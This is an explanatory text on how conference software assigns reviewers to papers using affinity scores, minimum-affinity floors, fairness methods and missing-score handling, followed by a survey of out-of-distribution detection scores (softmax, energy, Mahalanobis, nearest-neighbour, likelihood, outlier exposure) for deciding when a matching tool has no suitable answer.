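Kobren, Saha and McCallum (2019), in *Paper Matching with Local Fairness Constraints*, write out the calculation that several conference systems use to assign papers. Let A(i,j) be the affinity of reviewer *i* for paper *j*, and let x(i,j) be 1 if the reviewer gets the paper and 0 otherwise. The software chooses the values of *x* that

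maximise Σ x(i,j) A(i,j) over all pairs

subject to:

- Σᵢ x(i,j) = Cⱼ for each paper *j*
- Σⱼ x(i,j) ≤ Uᵢ for each reviewer *i*

Here Cⱼ is the number of reviews a paper needs and Uᵢ is the most papers a reviewer can take. Because of the equals sign, a paper that needs three reviews must get three reviewers, however low their affinities are.

A small version of the workshop, with three papers and three reviewers who each take one paper, shows what this does to a badly matched paper.

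| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 (tumour detection) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Paper 2 (scanner noise) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Paper 3 (legal liability) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reviewer A works on imaging but has also published on medical regulation. The software gets the highest possible total affinity, 1.7, by giving paper 1 to A, paper 2 to B and paper 3 to C. Paper 3, on liability, therefore goes to a reviewer with an affinity of 0.1, although A's affinity for it is 0.6. Moving A to paper 3 would lower the total, because the matches for the other papers would worsen by more than the match for paper 3 improved.

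Now suppose the organisers forbid any match below 0.3. Only A can take paper 3, B has to take paper 1, and C takes paper 2 at exactly 0.3. The total falls slightly, to 1.6, but every paper has a reviewer who scores at least 0.3.

If A had never written about regulation, A's affinity for paper 3 might be 0.2. No assignment would then meet the floor of 0.3, and the organisers could conclude that, by that standard, the pool held no suitable reviewer for the paper. Without the floor, the software would still assign paper 3 to C.

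However, the search for an assignment can fail even when every paper has a suitable reviewer. If A's affinity for paper 3 goes back to 0.6 and C's affinity for paper 2 drops from 0.3 to 0.2, every paper still has at least one reviewer above the floor. But only A is above the floor for paper 3, which leaves only B for both of the other papers.

| Change to the example | Without a floor | With a floor of 0.3 |
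|---|---|---|
| None | Paper 3 to C, total 1.7 | Paper 3 to A, total 1.6 |
| A's affinity for paper 3 falls to 0.2 | Paper 3 to C, total 1.7 | No assignment, and nobody suits paper 3 |
| C's affinity for paper 2 falls to 0.2 | Paper 3 to C, total 1.7 | No assignment, though someone suits each paper |

To tell the last two cases apart, the organisers need to check each paper's highest affinity before the assignment starts. If it is below the floor, the pool has no expert on that paper. Otherwise the pool has too few experts, or they are unevenly spread across topics, and recruiting one more reviewer for any of the competing papers might solve the problem.

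OpenReview's software has a "No Solution" message, but its guide, *How to run a paper matching*, explains the case where there are too few reviewers. In the guide's example, the papers need 150 assignments and the reviewers can take at most 100. A workshop with enough imaging specialists to cover all its papers would pass that test, even if one paper was about law and no reviewer was a lawyer.

The way OpenReview stores scores also guarantees each paper some candidates. To save space, the software can keep only each reviewer's top few papers, such as the top five. With thousands of submissions, some papers may not make any reviewer's list. The software then adds the five highest-scoring reviewers for each paper, even if the highest score is very low.

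### A zero that belongs to the reviewer

Affinity scores depend on publications, and some reviewers have none the software can use. A lawyer who has handled medical liability cases for twenty years but never published would be an excellent reviewer for paper 3. OpenReview's help page *I am a reviewer and I don't have papers for Expertise Selection* explains that such a reviewer gets no affinity score and the organisers decide what to do. The missing score contains no information about the paper.

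The matching guide instead describes the same reviewers as having an affinity of 0 with every submission. It tells organisers to switch on "Allow Zero Score Assignments" if any reviewers lack publications, because the software will otherwise find no solution. Once the missing value becomes a zero, the lawyer looks the same as an imaging specialist whose papers have nothing in common with the submission. A minimum affinity of 0.3 would exclude both, and the organisers might conclude that nobody could review the liability paper.

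*Into the Unknown* (Cousins, Payan and Zick, 2023) reports that nearly 40% of the Toronto system's scores were missing at AAAI 2021. The general reasons it gives for missing scores include reviewers opting out and publication records that are empty or too thin.

How the software handles missing data can change a reviewer's rank. Suppose the final score is the average of a keyword-match score and a text-similarity score. A reviewer with a keyword-match score of 0.8 and no text-similarity score gets 0.4 if the software counts the missing score as zero, but 0.8 if it averages only the scores it has. The AAAI 2021 organisers combined their data in a way meant to keep missing values from biasing the final scores. In OpenReview, organisers can choose a default score for reviewer-paper pairs that have no score, but any default is a guess at the reviewer's expertise.

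### Protecting the worst-served papers

Kobren and colleagues considered a floor on each match, as in the example, but note that it often leaves no valid assignment. They set the floor on each paper's total instead:

Σᵢ x(i,j) A(i,j) ≥ T for each paper *j*

If a paper needs three reviewers and the minimum total affinity *T* is 0.9, three affinities of 0.3 are enough, but so are 0.9, 0 and 0. A minimum total suits a conference that wants at least some expertise on every paper, but it doesn't ensure that each reviewer is qualified, and it can't show whether the reviewers' knowledge covers the whole paper. *Computational Support For Academic Peer Review* gives the example of a paper on machine learning and optimisation that gets three experts on machine learning and none on optimisation. The total affinity for that paper would still be high.

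Kobren and colleagues tested their methods on data from CVPR, a computer vision conference. The conference had 2,623 papers that needed three reviews each and 1,373 reviewers who could take up to six papers each. The papers needed about 96% of the available review slots, which left little room to move experts around. Each reviewer's affinity for a paper was between 0 and 1, so a paper's total affinity could be at most 3.

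| Method | Lowest total for any paper | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Highest overall total | 0.00 | 2.08 |
| FairIR | 0.27 | 2.05 |
| FairFlow | 0.77 | 1.69 |
| PeerReview4All | 0.77 | 1.96 |

When the software simply maximised total affinity across all papers, at least one paper got three reviewers with no measured affinity for it. Kobren and colleagues propose two other methods, FairIR and FairFlow. FairFlow did much better for the worst-served paper, but that paper's total of 0.77 is still only about 0.26 per reviewer. FairFlow also reduced the average considerably.

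Neither method started with a fixed standard of expertise. For this test, Kobren and colleagues searched for the best *T* that the pool would allow. *T* is lower when the pool has fewer experts, so the software can meet its "minimum" even when nobody is qualified. FairIR can also miss the minimum for a paper by as much as the highest affinity in the data, so a minimum of 0.9 guarantees nothing if any reviewer-paper pair has an affinity of 1.

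OpenReview's version of FairIR relaxes the floor even more readily. According to *OpenReview Matcher*, enforcing the floor can stall the matching, and each time this happens the software moves the floor closer to zero. This is sensible for a conference with a deadline, but each reduction is a sign that some papers have few good reviewers, and an author whose paper was affected would have no way to know.

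*PeerReview4All* (2018) uses no preset floor. It makes the affinities of the worst-served paper as high as possible, fixes that paper's reviewers, and repeats the process for the next worst. In the workshop example, it gives paper 3 to A, as the floor of 0.3 did. If A's affinity for paper 3 falls to 0.2, A still gets the paper, because 0.2 is better than 0.1. The total is then 1.2 instead of the possible 1.7, and the tumour paper loses its best reviewer so that the liability paper can have a slightly less unsuitable one. When a paper has no expert, this kind of fairness may make the other papers' matches much worse while barely improving its own.

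Cousins and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that the affinities are only estimates. Their method takes a range of plausible values for each affinity and picks the assignment with the best worst-case total. A reviewer with two publications might have an estimated affinity of 0.6 and a plausible range of 0.2 to 1.0, while a reviewer with fifty might have an estimate of 0.5 and a range of 0.4 to 0.6. Ordinary software would pick the first reviewer, whose estimate is higher. If the ranges are independent, the worst case is the lower end of each, so the cautious method picks the second.

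Cousins and colleagues consider independent ranges too pessimistic, because the affinities are unlikely to all be at their lowest at once, so they also use regions that limit the total error. They prove that the cautious method picks the same assignment as the ordinary one if the uncertainty is the same in every direction, so it helps only when the affinity estimates are more certain for some reviewer-paper pairs than for others.

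This method also fills every paper's quota, but its ranges could make a refusal more informative. If the upper end of every reviewer's range is below the floor, the pool probably has no expert. If only the lower ends are below it, the organisers know too little to tell and could ask the reviewers. The unpublished lawyer would have a range of 0 to 1, which is more accurate than a score of 0.

### How often the scores are wrong

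Any floor depends on the accuracy of the affinities. To test that accuracy, Stelmakh and colleagues asked computer scientists to name five to ten papers they had read in the past year and to rate their own expertise in reviewing each one, from 1 ("I am not qualified to review this paper") to 5 in steps of 0.25. They collected 477 ratings from 58 researchers, covering 463 papers. They encouraged participants to include papers that software might match incorrectly. Their instructions gave the example of a paper on how information spreads through social networks, which a naive program may match with a specialist in information theory who may have no expertise in the subject.

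The software was then given each researcher's 20 most recent papers and predicted which of two papers the researcher felt better qualified to review. In easy pairs, the researcher had rated one paper at 4 or more and the other at 2 or less. In hard pairs, both ratings were at least 4 but not equal. The methods got 12% to 30% of the easy pairs wrong and 36% to 43% of the hard ones. Guessing would get 50% of either kind wrong. The Toronto method, using titles and abstracts, got 20% of the easy pairs and 38% of the hard ones wrong.

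OpenReview later ran the same test on its recommended combination of SPECTER2 and SciNCL, which was wrong on 9% of easy pairs and 35% of hard ones. This is an improvement, but even the easy errors matter, because in each one the software ranked a paper the researcher could barely review, or couldn't review at all, above one well within the researcher's expertise.

The sample is small, and about 40% of the participants came from a single university, Carnegie Mellon. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that it doesn't represent computer science as a whole. The design also doesn't test whether scores are comparable across researchers, which is what a system most needs to know before reporting that nobody in the pool is an expert. Each comparison involves one researcher and two papers, whereas a search for an expert involves one paper and many researchers. A method could order every researcher's papers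 correctly and still give one researcher much higher scores overall than another.

The measure also uses only the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the error rates unchanged, but a floor of 0.3 would then exclude far more pairs. So the test can't show whether 0.3, or any other number, separates qualified reviewers from unqualified ones.

### Asking whether a reviewer is suitable

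*MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to judge whether a given reviewer is suitable for a given paper. The model must list the kinds of expertise the paper requires, look for evidence of each in the reviewer's publications, and then answer yes or no.

For each training paper, a larger language model writes a list of three to six criteria. One or two are core criteria with a weight of 5, and the others have a weight of 3 or 4. For the liability paper, the core criterion might be medical liability law (5), with diagnostic software (4) and clinical practice (3) as secondary ones. A yes requires evidence for at least one core criterion and one other. An imaging specialist with a long record on diagnostic software but no legal publications would fail, a distinction that an ordinary affinity score misses.

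Another language model acts as the judge and rewards the answer according to

reward = consistency × (weight of criteria addressed / total weight)

Consistency is 1 if the final yes or no follows from the evidence and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that covers law and software but omits clinical practice scores 9/12, or 0.75. Reporting that the reviewer has no publications on a criterion counts as addressing it, so the model can get full marks for a well-supported no. If it finds no legal expertise but still answers yes, it scores 0.

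Yang and colleagues tested the model on LR-Bench, a set of reviewers' ratings of their own expertise from *RATE* (2026), an earlier matching system. They counted ratings of 4 and 5 as suitable and lower ratings as unsuitable. The model correctly classified 71.6% of 610 pairs of papers and reviewers. It approved 81.9% of the suitable reviewers, and 62.1% of those it approved were suitable.

These percentages imply that 254 of the pairs were suitable and 356 were not, and that the model approved 127 of the unsuitable ones, or about 36%. When Yang and colleagues simply asked a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-Plus, to judge the pairs, it approved about 67% of the unsuitable ones. Its accuracy was 59.2%, hardly better than the 58.4% it would have got by rejecting every pair.

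The model's error rate on single pairs makes it hard to tell whether anyone in a whole pool is suitable. Suppose the software shortlists five reviewers for the liability paper and none is suitable. If the trained model made errors at the same rates as in the test, independently for each reviewer, it would reject all five only about 11% of the time. If one of the five were suitable, it would wrongly reject them all about 3% of the time. Errors on the same paper probably tend to occur together, which would raise the 11% figure.

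Some of the approvals may be less serious errors than they appear. In the survey by Stelmakh and colleagues, a rating of 3 meant that the researcher could provide an adequate review even though a substantial part of the paper was outside their expertise. If LR-Bench's reviewers understood a 3 in the same way, the test counted as unsuitable some adequate reviewers who might be useful to a workshop with no legal expert.

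Running this model on every pair would take too much computation, so Yang and colleagues use its outputs to train a faster embedding model. On three sets of comparisons, one of them from the gold-standard data, the faster model ordered 77.8% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 76.9% for the *RATE* system and 70.0% for the Toronto method.

But the faster model doesn't give a yes-or-no judgment, because it learns only which candidate should score higher, like the journal matchers that are trained to rank. Each training example pairs a reviewer the first model approved for a paper with one it rejected for the same paper. If the first model rejects every candidate, there is no pair to train on, so this half of the training leaves out the papers that could train the faster model to recognize a pool without experts. Yang and colleagues list scarce expertise among the practical constraints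 that their evaluation doesn't cover.

### What could a floor rest on?

A floor of 0.3 makes sense only if 0.3 means roughly the same amount of expertise for every pair. Affinity scales vary too much for one conference to borrow another's floor. In Kobren and colleagues' data from two years of CVPR, affinities ran from 0 to 1 in one year and from 0 to 11.1 in 2018, when the average was 0.36. A third conference used a scale from −1 to 1. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026) uses artificial data with an average affinity of about 0.8, so a floor of 0.3 would probably exclude few pairs there.

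Bids can also change a reviewer's score. AAAI 2021 added up several measures of similarity and raised the sum to a power that depended on the reviewer's bid. A power of 2 would reduce a sum of 0.5 to 0.25, and a power of 0.5 would raise it to 0.71. With powers like these, an eager reviewer would meet a minimum score of 0.3, and a reluctant reviewer with the same expertise would not.

The researchers' self-ratings do have an absolute meaning, because the scale describes what each level allows a reviewer to do. A conference could use such ratings to interpret its own affinity scores. It would ask reviewers to rate their expertise on a sample of papers, including some with low affinities, and check what share of reviewer-paper pairs at each score were rated at least 3. If the share were 80% at an affinity of 0.6 and 15% at 0.3, the organisers would know what they were excluding by setting the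 minimum at either score.

The sample must include low affinity scores because ordinary conference records mostly lack them, since reviewers usually report their expertise only on papers the software gave them. Stelmakh and colleagues note that this problem affected an earlier dataset, where nobody could see when the software had wrongly given an expert a low score. The user feedback on Manuscript Matcher had the same gap.

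Cousins and colleagues suggest that a conference could instead define affinity as the quality of the review that a reviewer would write, as judged by a senior reviewer, and train a model on past conferences to predict it. A predicted quality of 2 out of 5 would be a clear reason to look for someone else. But past records again cover only the reviewer-paper pairs that conferences chose, so the predictions would be weakest for badly matched pairs.

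### What organisers do with a badly matched paper

*OpenReview* (2026), a tutorial from the medical-imaging conference MICCAI that applies to any OpenReview venue, states that every submitted paper will receive the chosen number of reviewers. The sample settings allow matches with a score of zero. After the software runs, the organisers should check that reviewers with relevant expertise have the appropriate papers, and change the assignments by hand if necessary.

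A careful organiser might notice that the liability paper had gone to three imaging specialists and invite a lawyer from outside the pool, perhaps using a tool such as JANE, which can suggest experts. *Computational Support For Academic Peer Review* describes this as the difference between a closed world, in which the committee already exists, and an open world, in which the task is to find suitable people. OpenReview also lets organisers set a different number of reviewers for a particular paper, so they could lower the quota for the liability paper and fill the remaining places themselves, though the tutorial advises standard workshops to leave that setting blank.

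At a conference with thousands of papers, organisers need some way to decide which assignments to check. A low number of bids is an unreliable guide, because reviewers can't read thousands of abstracts and may not have seen the paper. Cousins and colleagues report that between 5% and 15% of papers at major AI conferences get fewer than three positive bids, but also that many of the missing bids would probably have been positive.

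*Computational Support For Academic Peer Review* points out that if the system records reviewers who don't bid as minimally willing to review anything, it uses them as wildcards and gives them the papers that are hardest to place. A paper that nobody wants may therefore go to the reviewers the system has the least information about.

A reviewer can also decline a paper. An imaging specialist who receives the liability paper may do so because the legal argument is beyond them, and that refusal is better evidence of a bad match than any affinity score. But OpenReview can store alternate reviewers for each paper and, according to the MICCAI tutorial, automatically substitute one when someone declines. The alternate comes from the same pool, so the paper may go to another imaging specialist.

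## How can a tool measure whether an input fits its corpus?

A tool that ranks candidates, such as a journal matcher or a reviewer-matching system, also needs a score for how familiar the input is, regardless of which candidate ranks first, because the ranking doesn't show whether the tool should answer at all. This score can come from numbers a classifier already produces, the input's distance to the corpus, a model of how likely such an input is, or extra training on examples the tool should refuse. These approaches need different data, and each gets some kinds of input wrong.

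### Scores from the classifier's own output

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. If that probability is too low for a manuscript, the tool reports no suitable match. A softmax classifier already computes this number, so the score needs no extra computation, and researchers still compare newer methods with it. But softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores.

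Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep this information. They take the sum that softmax divides by and turn it into a quantity named *energy*, a term from physics:

energy = −log(sum of e^(score j) over all journals j)

The logarithm is the natural one. A familiar input should have a low energy, which usually means a large negative number. Here are both scores for three manuscripts in a tool with three journals:

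| Raw scores | Top share | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | −2.24 |
| 10, 8, 8 | 0.787 | −10.24 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.500 | −10.69 |

The manuscripts with scores of (2, 0, 0) and (10, 8, 8) have the same top share because the gaps between their scores are the same, but their energies differ by 8. The manuscript with scores of (10, 10, 0) is like the paper on diabetes in pregnancy, which suits two journals equally well. Its top share is only 50%, so a tool that relied on the top share would refuse it before the (2, 0, 0) manuscript. A tool that relied on energy would refuse it last, because its energy is the lowest of the three.

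The two measures are closely related, as Liu and colleagues show:

log(top share) = energy + top score

Softmax in effect adds an input's energy to its top score. Familiar inputs tend to have low energies and high top scores, so the two partly cancel. In one example, a classifier of everyday photographs gave a familiar photograph a top share of 1.00 and a picture of a house number a top share of 0.99. Their energies, −11.19 and −7.11, were much easier to tell apart.

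Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs. Suppose a training article starts with raw scores of (0, 0, 0), and training raises the correct journal's score to 2 and lowers the other two to −1. The article's energy falls from −1.10 to −2.09. However, the training penalty depends only on the correct journal's share. Adding 8 to every score would lower the energy by 8 but leave the penalty unchanged. Unfamiliar manuscripts often have higher energies, but only as a by-product, since ordinary training doesn't require it.

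Energy can also mislead when the catalogue is large. If 5,000 journals all score 0 for a manuscript, its energy is −log(5,000), or −8.52. If one journal scores 8 and the rest score −8, the energy is −8.00. The manuscript without any good match appears to fit better, because thousands of indifferent scores add up to more than one strong one. The general formula, which *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* also gives, has a setting named the temperature, *T*:

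energy = −T × log(sum of e^(score j / T) over all journals j)

At a temperature of 0.5, the energies become −4.26 and −8.00, and the manuscript with one strong match correctly has the lower energy. Lower temperatures give more weight to the top score.

Changing the temperature can't restore information that is missing from the scores. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) traces some of the energy score's weaknesses to the classifier's last step, which converts an embedding into class scores. If an embedding has 512 numbers and there are ten classes, the embedding can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any score. Changes in some other directions hardly affect the scores. A classifier of biomedical journals learns to tell kidney papers from heart papers, but it is unlikely to learn to use a feature that marks legal argument, since its training articles contain almost none. The article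 on hospital negligence could therefore get nearly the same scores and energy as a paper on surgical safety.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It compares photographs from one class with the unfamiliar photographs that the classifier most confidently put in that class. The top scores averaged 8.96 for the familiar photographs and only slightly less, 8.14, for the unfamiliar ones. But the embeddings of the unfamiliar photographs were quite different, often in features that had almost no weight in that class's score.

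To fix this, they rescale the top score to between 0 and 1 and multiply it by a measure of how closely the input resembles the class average. The comparison uses the embedding both before and after the class's weights reduce some of its features. For the same class, the combined score averaged 0.65 for familiar photographs and 0.37 for unfamiliar ones. They chose that class to illustrate the idea, so the gap may not be typical.

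### Distance from the corpus

A tool can also ignore the class scores and check where the embedding lies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, represent each class by the average of its training embeddings and measure the distance from a new embedding *z* to the nearest average:

distance² = smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

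Here μ_c is the average training embedding for class *c*, and the *covariance matrix* Σ records how much the training embeddings vary around their class averages in each direction. This distance, called the *Mahalanobis distance*, gives more weight to differences in directions where the training embeddings vary little.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, which vary independently around a journal's average with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A manuscript that differs from the average only in the first number, by 3, is 1.5 standard deviations away. One that differs only in the second number, by 1.5, is 3 standard deviations away. The second manuscript is closer in straight-line distance but twice as far by the Mahalanobis distance, because the journal's articles rarely differ from the average that much in the second number.

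This method needs class labels and enough examples to estimate Σ, but it makes new classes easy to add. If a publisher launches a journal, the tool can average the embeddings of the journal's first articles and update Σ without retraining the classifier. Lee and colleagues tested this way of adding classes on images and found that it beat retraining the softmax classifier.

The method does badly when a journal's articles don't form a single cluster. A multidisciplinary journal may publish on ecology, surgery and physics, and the average of its embeddings could lie between the clusters, where it has published nothing. An out-of-scope manuscript whose embedding fell there would look like a typical article. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) found that even the embeddings of ordinary image classes did not follow the bell-shaped distribution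 that the method assumes.

The covariance matrix also causes problems. For embeddings of 768 numbers, it has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the matrix often has no inverse, so software has to substitute a *pseudo-inverse*. This gives zero weight to any direction in which the training embeddings don't vary. A manuscript could differ from every article in the corpus in such a direction without increasing its measured distance, even though that difference would be strong evidence that it was out of scope.

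Sun and colleagues avoid averages and covariances altogether. They scale every embedding to length one, measure the distance from the new input to each training example, and take the distance to the *k*-th nearest:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

Here z_(k) is the *k*-th nearest training embedding. The input is out of scope if this distance exceeds a threshold, which the designer sets using only familiar examples. The method doesn't need class labels or any assumption about the shape of the data, and it can handle a multidisciplinary journal because each article counts separately. The tool must store and search the corpus, but a search-based matcher already does both.

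The result depends on the embedding. Sun and colleagues found that raw distance worked poorly with an ordinary classifier's embeddings, and that scaling them to length one solved much of the problem. Training the model to place examples of the same class close together also helped.

The choice of *k* also matters. If *k* is small, a few stray articles, such as those from Heriot-Watt University that might match the historian's manuscript, can distort the result. If *k* is large, papers on rare subjects can look like poor matches. For example, if the corpus holds three articles on a tropical infection, a new paper on it may be close to its third neighbour but far from its fiftieth. Sun and colleagues used 50 for a collection with 5,000 training images per class, so their choice is no guide for a subject with three articles.

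In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) use a more recent variant that counts neighbours. They accept a classifier's answer if at least *N* training images lie within a distance *L* of the new image, which is the same as requiring the *N*-th nearest training image to be within *L*. They tested six embedding models with six image classifiers and measured how much accuracy improved as the tool refused more images. On their scale, 0 means no improvement and 1 is ideal.

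DINOv2 is an image model trained without labels. The largest version tested scored between 0.42 and 0.49 on the tuning images, while MobileNet-V2, a much smaller network, scored between 0.19 and 0.24. The best *N* was 1 for MobileNet-V2 and ranged from 7 to 60 for the DINOv2 model, so a value that suits one embedding may not suit another. Combining several embedding models did worse than using the best one alone. All the images belonged to classes that the classifiers knew, so the test measures how well distance predicts mistakes on unusual photographs, not how well it detects new classes.

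### How likely is this input?

A *generative model* learns to produce examples like those in its corpus and can usually also compute how probable a given example is. It seems natural to refuse inputs that such a model considers improbable. For a language model, one convenient score is the average surprise per word:

surprise = −log(probability of the whole text) / number of words

This method needs no class labels or examples of out-of-scope inputs, but with images it can rate unfamiliar inputs as a better fit than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it pictures of house numbers. They measured surprise in bits for each of the 3,072 values that make up an image. It averaged 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39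 for house numbers, so the house numbers were less surprising by about 3,300 bits per image.

The same reversal occurred with two other kinds of generative model and with several other pairs of image collections. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

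Nalisnick and colleagues trace the reversal to the spread of the data. The two collections have roughly the same average colour values, but the house numbers vary less around that average. Suppose a model describes 1,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most likely point has every measurement at zero, but the model almost never produces anything like it, because the squares of 1,000 typical measurements add up to about 1,000. The model would therefore assign a higher likelihood to data clustered tightly around zero than to the corpus, even though nothing in the corpus resembles that data.

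The experiments fit this account. Nalisnick and colleagues raised the likelihood of images by reducing their contrast, and images of a single uniform colour had the lowest surprise, at 0.59 bits.

A language model might have a similar weakness for bland text. A page of stock phrases about ethics approval and conflicts of interest isn't a manuscript, but it could be highly predictable to a model of biomedical articles, more so than an original paper with unusual terms. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) got more encouraging results for text in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They trained language models on a standard collection of English text and used surprise to pick out text from other sources. The AUROC, the chance that the score puts a familiar and an unfamiliar example in the right order, was 81% for the word-by-word model and 78% for the letter-by-letter model.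 For their image model, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers was only 16%, far worse than guessing.

### Training on examples of what to refuse

None of the scores so far requires examples of out-of-scope inputs. If the designer can collect some, there are several ways to use them.

One method is to add a "none of these" class with its own score, so that softmax can give it a share. If three journals score 2, 0 and 0, the top journal's share is 79%. Adding a "none" class that scores 4 reduces that share to about 12% and gives "none" 85%. But when Hendrycks and colleagues trained a reject class on their own outlier examples, they found it less effective than training an ordinary classifier to be unsure about those examples.

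Another is to train a separate classifier that judges only whether an input is in scope, like the one that selects articles for MEDLINE. It outputs a number *s* between 0 and 1, and a common training penalty is

−log(s) for an in-scope example, and −log(1 − s) for an out-of-scope one

The penalty is 2.30 if the classifier gives an out-of-scope article a score of 0.9, but only 0.11 if the score is 0.1. As with MEDLINE, this method works best when future rejected articles resemble past ones.

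*Outlier exposure*, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, keeps the original classes and changes the training. The classifier still learns to give familiar examples the right label, but it also sees a large, varied set of outliers and learns to spread its shares evenly over all classes when it gets one. The total penalty is

average of −log(share of the correct class) over familiar examples
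+ λ × average of [−(1/K) × sum of log(share of class i) over all K classes] over outliers

λ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 1 for text and 0.5 for images. Suppose a tool with three journals gives an article on bridge-building shares of 78.7%, 10.65% and 10.65%. The outlier penalty is then 1.57. Equal shares would give the lowest possible penalty, 1.10, so training pushes the shares towards equality. After training, the tool can use the top share as before, and it should be lower for unfamiliar inputs.

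For text classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from Wikipedia and tested on documents from other sources.

| Classifier's task | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of an internet discussion post | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Type of question | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Positive or negative film review | 61.6% | 89.3% |

With a threshold strict enough to catch 90% of the unfamiliar documents, the topic classifier wrongly refused 42.4% of the familiar ones. Outlier exposure reduced this rate to 4.9%.

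The outliers don't have to match what users will submit, but they have to be varied and realistic. Adding random noise to familiar images did not help an image classifier recognize other unfamiliar inputs. A classifier for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 hardly improved when its only outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from CIFAR-100, 30 outlier classes worked better than ten, but going beyond 50 added very little.

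Outliers that differ too obviously from the corpus can also make training less effective. Hendrycks and colleagues found that text outliers worked significantly better after being processed to resemble the corpus, because the network could otherwise rely on superficial cues. A journal matcher trained with Wikipedia outliers, for example, might learn to reject anything without the headings "Methods" and "Results". It would then accept the negligence article if its author had written a structured abstract with those headings. Abstracts from law, history and engineering journals would make better outliers because they look more like the in-scope ones.

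The even shares create a smaller problem because they train the tool to respond to an unfamiliar manuscript as it might to one that suits all its journals equally. A low top share could still mean either a poor fit or a tie among many journals.

Liu and colleagues instead train the energy directly, which gives it the purpose that ordinary training lacks. The designer picks a low limit for familiar examples and a higher one for outliers, and the penalty is

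max(0, energy − lower limit)² for a familiar example, and max(0, upper limit − energy)² for an outlier

With limits of −20 for familiar articles and −5 for outliers, a familiar article at −15 has a penalty of 25, and an outlier at −15 has a penalty of 100. The penalty is zero for familiar articles below −20 and outliers above −5.

The comparison used a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, with six other image collections as unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar photographs, the method based on the highest class probability wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images, and the energy score accepted 33%. After training with outliers, these rates fell to 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with the energy penalty. Training with outliers brought a larger gain than changing the score, but the outliers had to be chosen before deployment.

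### How the scores compare on near and far inputs

Sun and colleagues compared the main scores on one network, trained normally on CIFAR-10 without outliers. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each score wrongly accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The average covers five image collections, including the two shown.

| Score | House numbers | Places | Average |
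|---|---|---|---|
| Top share | 60% | 62% | 58% |
| Energy | 54% | 43% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9% | 84% | 38% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 28% | 48% | 29% |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best of these scores on house numbers and the worst on photographs of places. Its average matched the energy score's, although the two led to very different mistakes. The nearest-neighbour distance had the best average but was not the best on either of the collections shown.

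Most of the test images were quite unlike the photographs in CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues also tested more similar images from CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs but of other things. For that test, they used the network trained to place images of the same class close together.

| Score on the improved network | Far inputs (average) | Near inputs (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 17% | 46% |
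| Nearest-neighbour distance | 11% | 39% |

Even the better method accepted more than a third of the near inputs. A matcher that easily rejects the manorial courts manuscript might still accept many papers like the one on hospital negligence.

The text tests similarly differed in difficulty. The 97.7% for discussion posts came from tests on documents from other collections. Hendrycks and Gimpel's earlier figure of 75%, without outlier exposure, came from tests on held-back topics in the same collection. Those are probably harder to detect because the posts share a style and vocabulary.

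Differences of a few points between methods mean little unless the tests use the same network. Three of these studies tested the top share on the same image collections, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar one and house numbers as the unfamiliar one. The rates of false acceptance were 48% for Liu and colleagues, 60% for Sun and colleagues and 68% for Lee and colleagues. Much of that 20-point spread probably comes from the networks and their training. The survey by Tamang and colleagues compares many methods using the best figures from each original paper, without repeating the tests, so it can't separate a method's effect from its network's.

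Which score performs better can also depend on the performance measure. In Liu and colleagues' test on pictures of textures, energy accepted fewer unfamiliar images than the top share at the 95% threshold (53% against 59%), but it had a lower AUROC, which covers all thresholds (85% against 89%). A designer who had already chosen the 95% threshold would prefer energy, while one who had not yet chosen a threshold might prefer the top share.

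Tests on larger and newer networks haven't settled which score is best. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested their combined score on five network designs trained on ImageNet, using several collections of unfamiliar photographs, and report significant improvements over earlier methods. One of those methods, PostMax, divides the top score by the length of the embedding because its developers observed that unfamiliar images have longer embeddings. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that other studies found the opposite in some networks, where the division would make the results worse. The developers of a journal matcher would have to test the scores on their own embedding model with manuscripts they know to be out of scope, including some that are only slightly so.

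### Why a cosine of 0.5 has no fixed meaning

Nearest-neighbour distance is a convenient choice for a search-based journal matcher. Many such tools measure closeness by the cosine between two embeddings, and for embeddings of length one this contains the same information:

distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine

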